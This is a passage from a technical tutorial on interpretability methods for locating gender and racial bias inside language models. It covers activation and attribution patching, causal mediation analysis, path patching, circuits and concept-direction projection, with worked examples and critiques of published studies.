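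The two tests can give different results. Suppose two attention heads carry the name's information to the final position, and either one is enough to produce the whole 0.60. Copying one head's output from A to B recovers 100%, but copying one head's output from B to A changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the information. If both heads are required, copying one head's output from A to B does nothing, and copying one from B to A removes the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same argument to show that patching in only one direction can miss components that matter.

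*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful patch doesn't identify a unique mechanism. The patch shows that changing one component changes the answer, but changing a different component might work equally well.

Patching in both directions also helps reveal when a patch has damaged the model. Suppose a patch disrupts the model so badly that Yes and No get equal scores, for a logit difference of 0. In the A run, this looks like a success: (0 − 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.80) = 133%. In the B run, the same damage gives (0 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = −33%. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend checking each answer's score separately, since a logit difference can rise because one answer's score rose or because the other's fell.

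Values above 100% can occur without such a breakdown, because a patched run mixes two states that never occur together naturally. When *Represented but misread* (2026) copied activations between two versions of a model, one mixture scored −0.48, although the donor model scored only −0.04.

### Gender and race in patient descriptions

Ahsan and colleagues used patching to find where models represent a patient's gender and race. They asked four models to write short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease. OLMo-7B-Instruct made the patient a woman in 98% of its descriptions for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and 94% for multiple sclerosis. In the United States, women make up about 64% of sarcoidosis patients and 76% of multiple sclerosis patients.

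The prompts did not mention gender, so there was no word to swap. Ahsan and colleagues used the sentence "The patient is Male" as the donor. They took the MLP activation at the word "Male" in each layer and copied it into each position of the other prompt at the same layer. Their measure was

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model writes "Male" before the patch and $p^*$ the probability afterwards. Over six diseases, the average score was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name.

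When OLMo-7B then wrote full descriptions, this patch failed to flip the patient's gender. An earlier version of the paper by Ahsan and colleagues states this outright. When they multiplied the copied activation by 2 or more, every description was of a man. The text remained about as fluent as before. The other three models gave mixed results:

| Model | Layer patched | Disease | Men before | Men after the patch | Men after a scaled patch |
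|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | Multiple sclerosis | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | Sarcoidosis | 6% | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | Multiple sclerosis | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | Sarcoidosis | 7% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 39 | Multiple sclerosis | 10% | 96% | 96% |

Llama and the smaller OLMo model needed scaling, but Gemma and the larger OLMo model did not. The best layer also varied widely between models, so a result from one is a poor guide to which layer to examine in another.

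Race was harder to change than gender. OLMo-7B described 74% of its hepatitis B patients as Asian and 69% of its sarcoidosis patients as Black, compared with about 21% and 38% in US studies. Patches affected race at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20. In most of the models, patching one layer was not enough. For sarcoidosis in Gemma, patching a single layer gave the intended race in 23% of descriptions, scaling raised this only to 24%, and patching a window of layers raised it to 91%. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about race is more spread out than information about gender.

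The results for OLMo-7B only partly fit this explanation. For hepatitis B, patching layer 4 alone produced a Hispanic patient in 98% of descriptions when the target was Hispanic, but a White patient in only 13% when the target was White. For Black patients, the single-layer patch reached 72%, a window of three layers only 8%, and the widest window, up to eleven layers, 73%. If race were simply spread across neighboring layers, adding two of them should not have undone the effect. The widest windows may have succeeded partly because of the joint effects that Zhang and Nanda warn about.

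### Giving a patient a gender by patching

Ahsan and colleagues also used patches to test a clinical judgment. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, none of which mentioned depression, and replaced the gendered words with "patient". They asked OLMo-7B whether the patient was at risk of depression. They doubled the residual stream from "Male" or "Female" and inserted it at the prompt's last token at layer 18. For race, they did the same with "White" or "Black" at layer 20.

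When the patient's group was set by patching, the model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for female than for male patients (±2.2 over four wordings of the question), and 8.25 points more often for Black than for White patients (±5.8). When the prompt stated the group in words, the differences were 3.6 and 4.3 points. The two methods agree closely for gender. For race, patching had almost twice the effect, but the results varied so much between wordings that the difference between methods may be due to chance.

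As a check, some prompts also included a request to name the patient's group. The model's answer matched the inserted gender about 95% of the time and the inserted race about 78% of the time, and it was never the opposite group.

In a second task, the model listed possible diagnoses for a described patient. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed by an average of 0.24 places between the male and female versions of the description and by 0.08 between the Black and White versions. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from a single medical case.

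### What a scaled patch shows

Let $a_D$ be the donor's activation, $a_R$ the recipient's own, and $c$ the scaling factor. A scaled patch changes the recipient's activation by

$$c\,a_D - a_R = (a_D - a_R) + (c - 1)\,a_D$$

The first term is the natural difference between the runs. The second adds extra copies of the whole donor activation, including the parts unrelated to gender. If only the scaled patch works, the later layers respond to something in the donor's activation once it is large enough, but this doesn't show that an activation of ordinary size carries information about gender from that place to the answer.

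Another result from Ahsan and colleagues makes it unlikely that just any oversized activation would have turned the patients into men. OLMo-7B wrote mostly about men when the disease was colon cancer. Copying the activation for "preeclampsia" into those prompts raised the share of women from 8% to 96% without scaling, and to 100% when the activation was doubled. The activation's content clearly mattered, since it had nearly its full effect at its original size.

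The natural-size result is the one that matters for tracing a bias. If a patch in the hiring example recovers 10% at natural size and 100% at five times that size, the location accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.60, although it may still be a good place to try an edit. It helps to report the two figures separately, as Robbani does with full replacement and fivefold amplification.

### Changing one word in a persona

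Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect of swapping a single word. They told Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that it was, for example, "an Asian student", "a Black student" or "a dumb student". Each label was one token, so token positions lined up across prompts. They gave the model about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

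For each of ten pairs of personas, Poonia and Jain kept the questions that the first persona answered correctly and the second answered wrongly. They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose, compared with the average for all four options:

$$\Delta_r = \Delta l_{\text{correct}} - \Delta \bar{l}_{\text{ABCD}}$$

The largest effects came from MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP, patching only the position of the label had almost the same effect as patching every position, but the effect at that position faded quickly in later MLPs. The early MLPs influenced the answer only through later layers. Several attention heads in the middle layers attended more to racial labels than to other labels, and this attention fell when Poonia and Jain replaced the early MLP activations with those from a persona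 such as "good student". The results fit the route suggested by the research on factual recall.

However, an effect from patching the first MLP is weak evidence for this route. The first MLP works on a vector still close to the embedding, so patching it at the changed word resembles changing the word. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task.

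It is also unclear how much of the traced effect has to do with race. The model answered 188 questions correctly only with the White persona and 157 only with the Black persona, a flip rate of 2.5%. The swap had no clear direction, since McNemar's test gives 2.6, below the significance threshold of 3.84. Its flip rate also lies between those of two swaps of words with similar meanings. Swapping "dumb" for "bad" flipped 3.5% of the questions, and swapping "good" for "sharp" flipped 1.0%.

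Poonia and Jain also found that activations from a neutral persona, "helpful assistant", improved the answers of the Asian and White personas. They take this as a sign that these identities introduce a bias that harms the model's reasoning. But they had kept only questions on which the neutral persona did better, so its activations were likely to help. Over all the questions, the neutral persona was right and the Asian persona wrong on 262, and the reverse was true on 227, which is not a significant difference.

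### A faster approximation

Patching every cell is expensive. With 28 layers and a prompt of 400 tokens, one pair of names requires 11,200 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these results at once from the slope of the output:

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_{a_R} m \cdot (a_D - a_R)$$

Here $m$ is the recipient's logit difference, and the gradient $\nabla_{a_R} m$ gives how fast $m$ changes with each number in the activation. The method requires one ordinary run for each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

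In the earlier toy model with two numbers per vector, the gradient at the end of the network is the answer direction, (2, 0). The difference between the runs is (0.3, 2.0), so attribution patching gives an estimate of 0.60, which is exactly right. In earlier layers the estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the slope stays the same from B's activation to A's. If the score stops rising halfway, the estimate is twice the true effect. Attribution patching is best for making a shortlist of cells, which the investigator then tests with actual activation patching.

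*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) applies this method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a cab on a phone, and the model must say who was uncomfortable using it. The paper compares prompts with and without a sentence that settles the question. It also compares cases where the target answer contradicts a stereotype with cases where it fits one.

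In all three models, the estimated influence on the answer peaked at the final layer. Probes that separated correct answers from stereotyped ones did best much earlier, at layer 15 in Llama and between layers 21 and 23 in the other two. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart.

A peak at the final layer is expected with the residual stream. The influence first became detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the others, before the probes peaked, so the models were not storing the information unused until the end. The probes and the attribution scores also came from different comparisons, so their peaks may not concern exactly the same information.

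Tumurchuluun and colleagues then removed individual features and measured the change on a separate test of stereotypes. Some removals reduced the measured bias and others increased it. A feature's layer explained less than 0.2% of the variation in these effects, so it was almost useless for predicting what removing the feature would do.

### Controls

A high score in the grid can come from a programming error, from general disruption, or from information that has nothing to do with the group. Different donors and locations help to separate these causes. In the hiring example, each control changes what goes into the run with name B:

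| Control | What the investigator copies | Result if the original finding is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | The B run's own activation | The score stays at exactly 0.20 |
| Random component | The A run's output from randomly chosen heads, as many as in the original patch | Much lower recovery |
| Unrelated donor | An activation from a prompt about something else | No consistent shift towards A's answer |
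| Same-group donor | An activation from a run with another name from B's group | A shift no larger than swapping those two names in the prompt |
| Shuffled donor | An activation from a different résumé with name A | A shift towards A's answer that doesn't depend on the other candidate's merits |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states and testing on new kinds of prompts. It is also useful to patch a place where the patch should have no effect, as *Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes for models that process speech. Patching the answer position at layer 1 had almost no effect, so copying did not itself disturb the output. Patching all positions at a later layer moved the output, but sometimes in the wrong direction.

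The shuffled donor is the most revealing control for the 95% score at the final position. Suppose a weak candidate with name A has a logit difference of −1.50. If copying the late activation from that run into the run of a strong candidate with name B moves the logit difference to about −1.40, the activation carries the model's overall assessment of the candidate, and the name's effect is only a small part of it. Editing that location could damage the model's ability to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. The investigator should then look at smaller components, such as the attention heads that moved information about the name to that position.

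A search over thousands of cells will also turn up some high scores by chance. To check for this, the investigator can use half of the 200 résumés and half of the 20 name pairs to choose the cells, then measure those cells again on the other half. Suppose three heads in layers 12 to 14 recover 60% of the effect on the new pairs, while random sets of three heads recover 4%. The three heads are then good candidates for carrying the name's effect to the answer, but the investigator still has to find out how the other 40% gets there.

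## Separating direct from indirect routes with causal mediation analysis

The three heads recovered 60% when they carried name A's signal in name B's run. Removing their signal from name A's run could give a different figure. Causal mediation analysis defines both quantities and explains why they can differ. The method comes from research on treatments, and *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in language models. The paper explains the method with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects their health, so the drug affects health both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In the hiring example, the name swap is the treatment, the logit difference is the outcome, and the mediator is any component the investigator chooses.

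An investigator can run a model on both prompts, and on any mixture of the two, and so compute the effects exactly for each prompt. This is impossible in a medical trial, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

### One head, four runs

Take one of the three heads and run the model with every combination of name and head output. The scores are invented.

| Name in the prompt | Source of the head's output | Logit difference |
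|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0.20 |
| B | A | 0.35 |
| A | B | 0.50 |
| A | A | 0.80 |

Write $y(A, B)$ for the score when the prompt contains name A and the head has the output it would produce for name B. With name B as the baseline, the total effect (TE) is the result of swapping the name and letting everything change:

$$\text{TE} = y(A,A) - y(B,B) = 0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the result of keeping name B in the prompt and changing only the head:

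$$\text{NIE} = y(B,A) - y(B,B) = 0.35 - 0.20 = 0.15$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the result of swapping the name while holding the head at its old value, so that the effect has to bypass it:

$$\text{NDE} = y(A,B) - y(B,B) = 0.50 - 0.20 = 0.30$$

"Natural" means that the head always has an output that one of the two names produces, never an artificial one such as zero.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.45, which is 0.15 less than the total effect. The difference is due to an interaction, in which the head matters more when the rest of the model is also processing name A. Adding the head's signal to B's run raises the score by 0.15, but removing it from A's run lowers the score by 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. This could happen if a later MLP responds strongly only when it receives signals from both this head and another.

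Some authors define the direct and indirect effects so that they add up to the total. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which here gives 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The head then accounts for half of the bias, compared with a quarter under the first definition. Publishing all four scores lets readers calculate either figure.

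Interaction also means that the indirect effects of separate components need not add up to the whole effect. Two heads that can each produce the full 0.60 alone have indirect effects that sum to 1.20, while two heads that have an effect only when patched together have separate effects that sum to zero. Adding effects can also count the same signal twice, because when one head passes its signal to a later one, patching either head can produce the same 0.15.

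"Direct" has a second meaning in this literature. Poonia and Jain use it for what a component adds straight to the output, excluding its influence through later layers. They measure this by exchanging the component's output just before the final normalization, where the exchange can't affect any later layer. In the hiring example, the head's direct contribution in this sense is part of the 0.15 that passes through the head, not part of the swap's direct effect, which bypasses it.

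### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.

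Their intervention, called set-gender, replaced the profession with a word of the opposite gender to the stereotype. "The man said that" gave 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as a proportional change:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

The average effect over all the prompts was 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for the largest version. It was only 0.12 for an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, so the effect comes from training.

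However, this intervention doesn't isolate the stereotype. "He" is the expected pronoun after "the man", regardless of what the model associates with nurses. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "the nurse" would still have a total effect of 12.1 if its ratio for "the man" were 13.1. Some components that carry the effect may only help the model choose the right pronoun.

For each prompt, Vig and colleagues patched individual neurons, their term for single numbers in a layer's vector, at the profession word. In GPT-2 small, patching the top 4% of neurons together had the same effect as patching all of them, and 57% of that top group came from the embeddings and the first layer. The early location is unsurprising, as with any patch of the changed word's embedding.

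They also concluded that neurons amplify one another. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while patching all of them at once gave an effect of 112.3. Much of this gap may come from the measure, which uses the ratio of two probabilities. That ratio is the exponential of their logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. For example, two components that each multiply the ratio by 10 have separate effects of 9, which sum to 18, but a joint effect of 99. On a logarithmic scale, the joint effect of 112.3 becomes about 4.7, close to the sum of 4.0. This comparison is rough because 112.3 is an average over prompts with very different ratios, but it gives another reason to use the logit difference.

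### The attention heads

To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used a true demographic swap, changing "she" to "he" in the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if the pronoun refers to the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if it refers to the farmer. They compared the probabilities of the two continuations. They used the attention weights as mediators, since these determine how much information each head takes from each earlier word.

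On the WinoBias examples, the total effect was far smaller than for the professions. It was 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest version. Those figures exclude examples with a negative effect and the quarter of the remaining examples with the smallest effects. Without this filter, they fall to 0.12 and 0.66.

Patching ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a small group can match the full set partly because it leaves those heads out.

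Unlike the neurons, the heads behaved almost additively. The sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The direct and indirect effects also came close to adding up to the total. Vig and colleagues show that this happens when a mediator is worth the same in both runs:

$$y(A,A) - y(A,B) = y(B,A) - y(B,B)$$

The head in the hiring example fails this test because the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.15. In GPT-2 small, a line fitted to the two sides across heads and examples had a slope of 1.04, with considerable scatter ($R^2$ = 0.78).

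The concentration in a few heads also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict the next word. In models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, the result depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

### Later revisions of the method

Choosing the heads with the largest separate effects works less well in newer models. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, compared this approach with a search for the set of heads that has the largest joint effect. With 10% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the two methods scored almost the same on WinoBias (0.108 and 0.109). In Llama-3.2-1B, the joint search reached 0.752, while ranking heads separately reached only 0.279. An investigator who has found three promising heads should therefore patch them together as well as one at a time.

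In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used mediation analysis to examine what debiasing does inside GPT-2 small. One debiasing method trained the model further on text with gendered words swapped. Another increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also fine-tuned a copy on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments, without debiasing.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Total effect |
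|---|---|
| Original | 2.865 |
| Swapped training text | 2.046 |
| More dropout | 1.858 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 0.122 |

The order of the models is more trustworthy than the figures themselves, because all three sets of figures put these four models in the same order. The figures are inconsistent with each other. The original model's total of 2.865 is lower than its figures for both stereotypically male professions (3.964) and stereotypically female ones (30.227), but an average over nearly the same professions could not be lower than both.

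Jeoung and Diesner interpret the large drop in the total effect after fine-tuning as reduced sensitivity to gender bias, but the total effect would also fall if the model had become worse at matching pronouns to words like "man". Other tests of bias gave conflicting results. On CrowS-Pairs, which checks how often a model prefers stereotypical sentences, the score fell from 56.9 to 55.0 with swapped text but rose to 57.6 with more dropout.

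Indirect effects changed most in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as a layer. The most influential heads were in layer 0 of the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped text, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning on toxic comments. A map of the influential heads therefore applies only to the version of the model tested.

Another revision concerns what counts as a mediator. In fairness research, the mediator is usually a fact about the person that is correlated with race, such as the number of previous offenses. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) instead uses a layer of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. Steering at that layer mainly reduced the direct effect of race and left the indirect effect unchanged or slightly higher in several settings. The paper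 describes the indirect effect as bias through correlated features. But in one version of its test only race changed, so the indirect effect there can only be the effect of race through that layer.

### From components to routes

A head's indirect effect of 0.15 doesn't show how its signal reaches the answer. The head might write straight to the output, or a later head might read its signal first. Ordinary patching can't separate these cases because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patch affects every later component. Path patching restricts the patch to one connection, from a sender to a receiver.

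*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the procedure for GPT-2 small. Applied to the hiring example, with a head in layer 12 as the sender and one in layer 14 as the receiver, it works like this:

1. Run the model with each name and store the activations.
2. Run it with name B, but give the sender its output from the A run. Hold all other heads at their B values, let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver would now produce.
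3. Run it with name B again, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

If the score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the route through the receiver accounts for 0.10 of the sender's 0.15 effect. To measure the direct route to the output, the investigator uses the final residual stream as the receiver. Even this direct route can pass through the MLPs, because they recompute their outputs.

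The number of possible routes grows quickly. A model with two layers has four: past both layers, through the first, through the second, or through both. With 28 layers there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, even before dividing the layers into heads and MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, therefore start from a hypothesis about which routes matter. They feed the original input through those routes and a different input through all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. The score is

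$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change in the output}}{\text{average change when no route keeps the original input}}$$

Suppose we keep name A on the routes through the three hiring heads and use name B everywhere else, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The hypothesis then explains 1 − 0.10/0.60 = 83% of the effect for this pair.

A plausible explanation can miss most of an effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard explanation of how two attention heads in a small model continue repeated text, and it accounted for only 28% of those heads' effect. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 49%. The test is strict because it averages the size of each error, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

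### Gender in search models

Chen and colleagues used path patching to trace gender through five search models that turn the query and the document into separate vectors and compare them. The test set had 118 queries in which gender should not matter, with male, female and neutral versions of each document.

In models that use the vector at a special first token to represent the document, ordinary patching showed the effect moving from the gendered words to that token in the later layers. In models that average the vectors at all positions, the effect stayed at the gendered words. Path patching to the final residual stream identified five heads in the last two layers of the six-layer models. The two strongest, heads 3 and 11, were in the last layer.

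The researchers next worked backwards, using those two heads as receivers. In one model, a head in the layer before sent part of the male-female difference to head 3, with a patching effect of 0.08. This figure does not mean 8% of the difference. Chen and colleagues use

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1 + (s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

where $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the scores of the two documents. The denominator prevents tiny differences from producing huge percentages. As a result, a patch that closes a gap of 1 completely scores only 0.71.

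The same heads appeared in several models, including heads 3 and 11 in the last layer of the twelve-layer BERT model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the other models are versions of DistilBERT, a compressed copy of BERT, and may have inherited these heads. In MiniLM, the effect was spread over more heads.

To check the result, Chen and colleagues replaced the output of the selected heads with its average over all documents. This generally reduced the score differences, but it failed for the largest differences between gendered and neutral documents. In many of those cases, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". The swap therefore changed word matching as well as gender, and the neutral document scored differently partly because it matched the query better. Excluding these cases made the results more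 uniform.

### Circuits of connections

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) ranked all the connections between a model's components, called edges, at once. A set of important edges is a circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Llama-2 has about 1.6 million, so the paper used edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient shortcut from attribution patching to edges.

For nationality, they compared prompts such as "Afghan people are so" with "Emirati people are so" and measured the total probability of positive words (or negative ones, for some nationalities) among the ten most likely next words. For gender, they replaced the profession in sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" with "broadcaster", which was nearly gender-neutral for the models, and counted male or female words.

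They conclude that a few edges contain the bias, but it seems more spread out than that. Reducing the measure by 90% required removing up to 40% of the edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 large. The top-ranked edges were also general. For nationality in both GPT-2 models, the top edge connected the last MLP to the output, a connection that probably matters for almost any prediction.

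The circuits depended on the wording. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality prompt hardly changed its meaning, but the important edges for the two versions overlapped little. The gender circuits for a sentence about a mistake and one about a miracle overlapped substantially. The nationality and gender circuits shared few edges.

Fine-tuning also noticeably changed the important edges in each model's circuit. This happened both with text that was positive about every country and with Shakespeare, even though training on Shakespeare did not change the bias. Some of the change may come from instability in the edge ranking, since adding two words to the prompt also reordered it. Either way, an investigator needs to repeat the search after any further training.

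Chandna and colleagues then replaced the activations on the top edges with those from an altered input. They measured the bias and the model's performance on two unrelated tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical and finding the names of people, places and organizations.

| Model and edges replaced | Prompts | Bias | Grammar | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 400 | Nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
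| GPT-2 small, 400 | Gender (mistake) | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 large, 1,000 | Nationality | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 large, 1,000 | Nationality with "As expected," | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2, 3,000 | Nationality with "As expected," | −35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2, 3,000 | Gender (mistake) | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

In GPT-2 large, the same procedure increased the bias for one wording and cut it by 71% for the other. The damage to other tasks ranged from severe to none. The altered inputs for the language tasks replaced nouns with "XYZ" or swapped words, which could disrupt these tasks through many edges. Replacing the same number of random edges would therefore help show how much of the damage comes from the bias circuit in particular.

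### Mixed states and compensation

Two of the four runs in the hiring example mix the two names' states. Yan and colleagues note that such a patch gives later components values that neither prompt would produce. The natural direct and indirect effects therefore measure exactly how the model responds to an artificial mixture, and that response may differ from anything it does in normal use.

The risk grows when a search selects components for the size of their effect. Yan and colleagues increased the bias measure by about 8,655 on the profession prompts by patching at most 15% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. Vig and colleagues had found a total effect of 112 for the actual word swap in that model. Patching a set of neurons that has 77 times the effect of the swap can't explain how the swap works. In the hiring example, a joint effect well above 0.60 would be a similar warning.

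Later components can also compensate for a change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer often made up for part of the loss. Dropout during training might teach a model to cope with missing parts, but the compensation also occurred in models trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the outputs of individual attention heads and compared each head's direct contribution to the correct word's score with how far that score fell. For many heads in later layers, the score fell by less than the head's direct contribution, but the compensation was usually only partial.

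An important head can look minor if later heads compensate for its removal. To check for this in the hiring example, the investigator can remove the head's signal from A's run again while holding all later heads at their A values. Suppose the score now falls by 0.45, compared with 0.30 when the later heads were free to respond. The later heads had therefore made up for a third of the loss. If the score instead falls by only 0.10, the later heads were passing on or strengthening the signal, and path patching can identify which ones.

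## Projecting the internal difference onto concept directions

Patching can show that three heads carry the name's effect to the answer, but not what information they carry. The difference between the two runs might encode that the candidate is a woman, that the candidate is less competent, or that hiring this person is risky. To find out, an investigator can choose a direction to represent each idea and measure how far the swap moves the activations along it.

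### From a difference to a score

The investigator chooses a token position, such as the final one, and subtracts the two activations there at every layer:

$$\Delta x^{\ell} = x_A^{\ell} - x_B^{\ell}$$

The next step is to build a concept direction from separate text. For competence, this could be a set of sentences about skilled people and a matching set about unskilled people. The most common method takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets. As *Selective Steering* (2026) defines it,

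$$d^{\ell} = \mu_{\text{skilled}}^{\ell} - \mu_{\text{unskilled}}^{\ell} \qquad\qquad c^{\ell} = \frac{d^{\ell}}{\lVert d^{\ell} \rVert}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average and $c$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The projection is the dot product $\Delta x^{\ell} \cdot c^{\ell}$, which the investigator plots by layer. Some papers instead score each prompt separately and subtract the scores, which gives the same number.

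The two sets should differ only in the concept. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", so that subtraction cancels the shared topic and wording. It avoids negated sentences because negation has its own direction, which would mix with the truth direction. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that a difference of means covered a wide range of unrelated topics.

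Another method trains a classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights as the direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions from the two methods using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of four cases but 0.80 in the fourth, so it is worth checking that a result holds with both methods.

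### When two directions overlap

Suppose a model's vectors have three numbers. At some layer, the name swap changes the activation by (3, 1, 0). The group direction is (1, 0, 0) and the competence direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection on competence is

$$3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0 = 2.6$$

It looks as if the model considers candidate A much more competent. But the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, so moving 3 units along the group direction automatically adds 1.8 to the competence score. Removing the group direction from the difference leaves (0, 1, 0), whose projection on competence is only 0.8. In general, for a group direction $g$ of length 1,

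$$\Delta x \cdot c = (\Delta x \cdot g)(g \cdot c) + \Delta x_{\perp} \cdot c$$

where $\Delta x_{\perp}$ is the difference without its group part.

Whether 2.6 or 0.8 is the better answer depends on why the directions overlap. If the sentences about skilled people mention more men, the competence direction contains gender by accident, and the 1.8 is an error. But the directions could also overlap because the model stereotypes one group as more competent, and subtracting the 1.8 would then discard the bias the investigator is looking for. The investigator can help distinguish these cases by rewriting the sentences so that both sets mention each group equally often. If the overlap persists, the sentences are a less likely cause. It is best to report both figures in either case.

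Making the directions perpendicular doesn't necessarily separate their effects. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) did this with directions for personality traits, and steering became much less effective, possibly because the traits rely on shared meaning. *VIAS* (2026) reduced the overlap between directions for different values and then steered three models towards one value at a time. In all three, the average change in the other values was at least as large as the average gain in the intended value. Directions with little overlap can still have entangled effects because later layers may combine them.

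### Depth, chance and reused pairs

Activations get longer as they pass through the network. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average length in Llama-3.2-1B rose from 9.26 at the first layer measured to 941.86 at the last. If a swap changed the activation by the same proportion at every layer, its projection would grow about a hundredfold, and the bias would appear to build up in late layers.

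Dividing by the activation's length is a rough correction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that a few huge coordinates can dominate that length while barely changing between inputs. A better unit is the standard deviation of ordinary prompts' projections at the same layer. In this unit, a projection of 2.6 where the standard deviation is 1.3 is a larger shift than a projection of 26 where it is 20.

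The direction for a concept also changes with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that most of its directions were nearly perpendicular to their counterparts in distant layers. The investigator should therefore build a separate direction at each layer and compare directions only within a layer.

Any difference will have some projection on any direction, so the result needs a baseline. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. The difference between almost any two real prompts could have a larger cosine with a concept direction, because activations share structure that random vectors lack. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) describes a similar problem when models imitate survey answers: even their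 errors for an irrelevant identity tend to align.

Differences between real inputs make a stricter baseline. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) projected the differences between matching words in two languages onto a direction for that language pair. Most of these projections were clearly positive, while the projections of differences between random words averaged about zero. For a name swap, the investigator can reuse the same-group swaps and matched paraphrases from the behavioral test as the baseline.

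Finally, the investigator must not project the same pairs that produced the direction. If 20 name swaps cause unrelated changes of equal length, each change still has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, with their average, because it is part of that average. This is twelve times the random baseline. Using new names and new résumés for the projection avoids the problem.

### A direction for expertise

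Fuentes and Mueller used projection to study how a model represents its user's competence. They wrote one set of sentences for experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and one for novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged the activations over the words of each sentence and then over each set, and took the difference between the two averages as the expertise direction. They computed a prompt's expertise score by projecting its last token's activation onto this direction.

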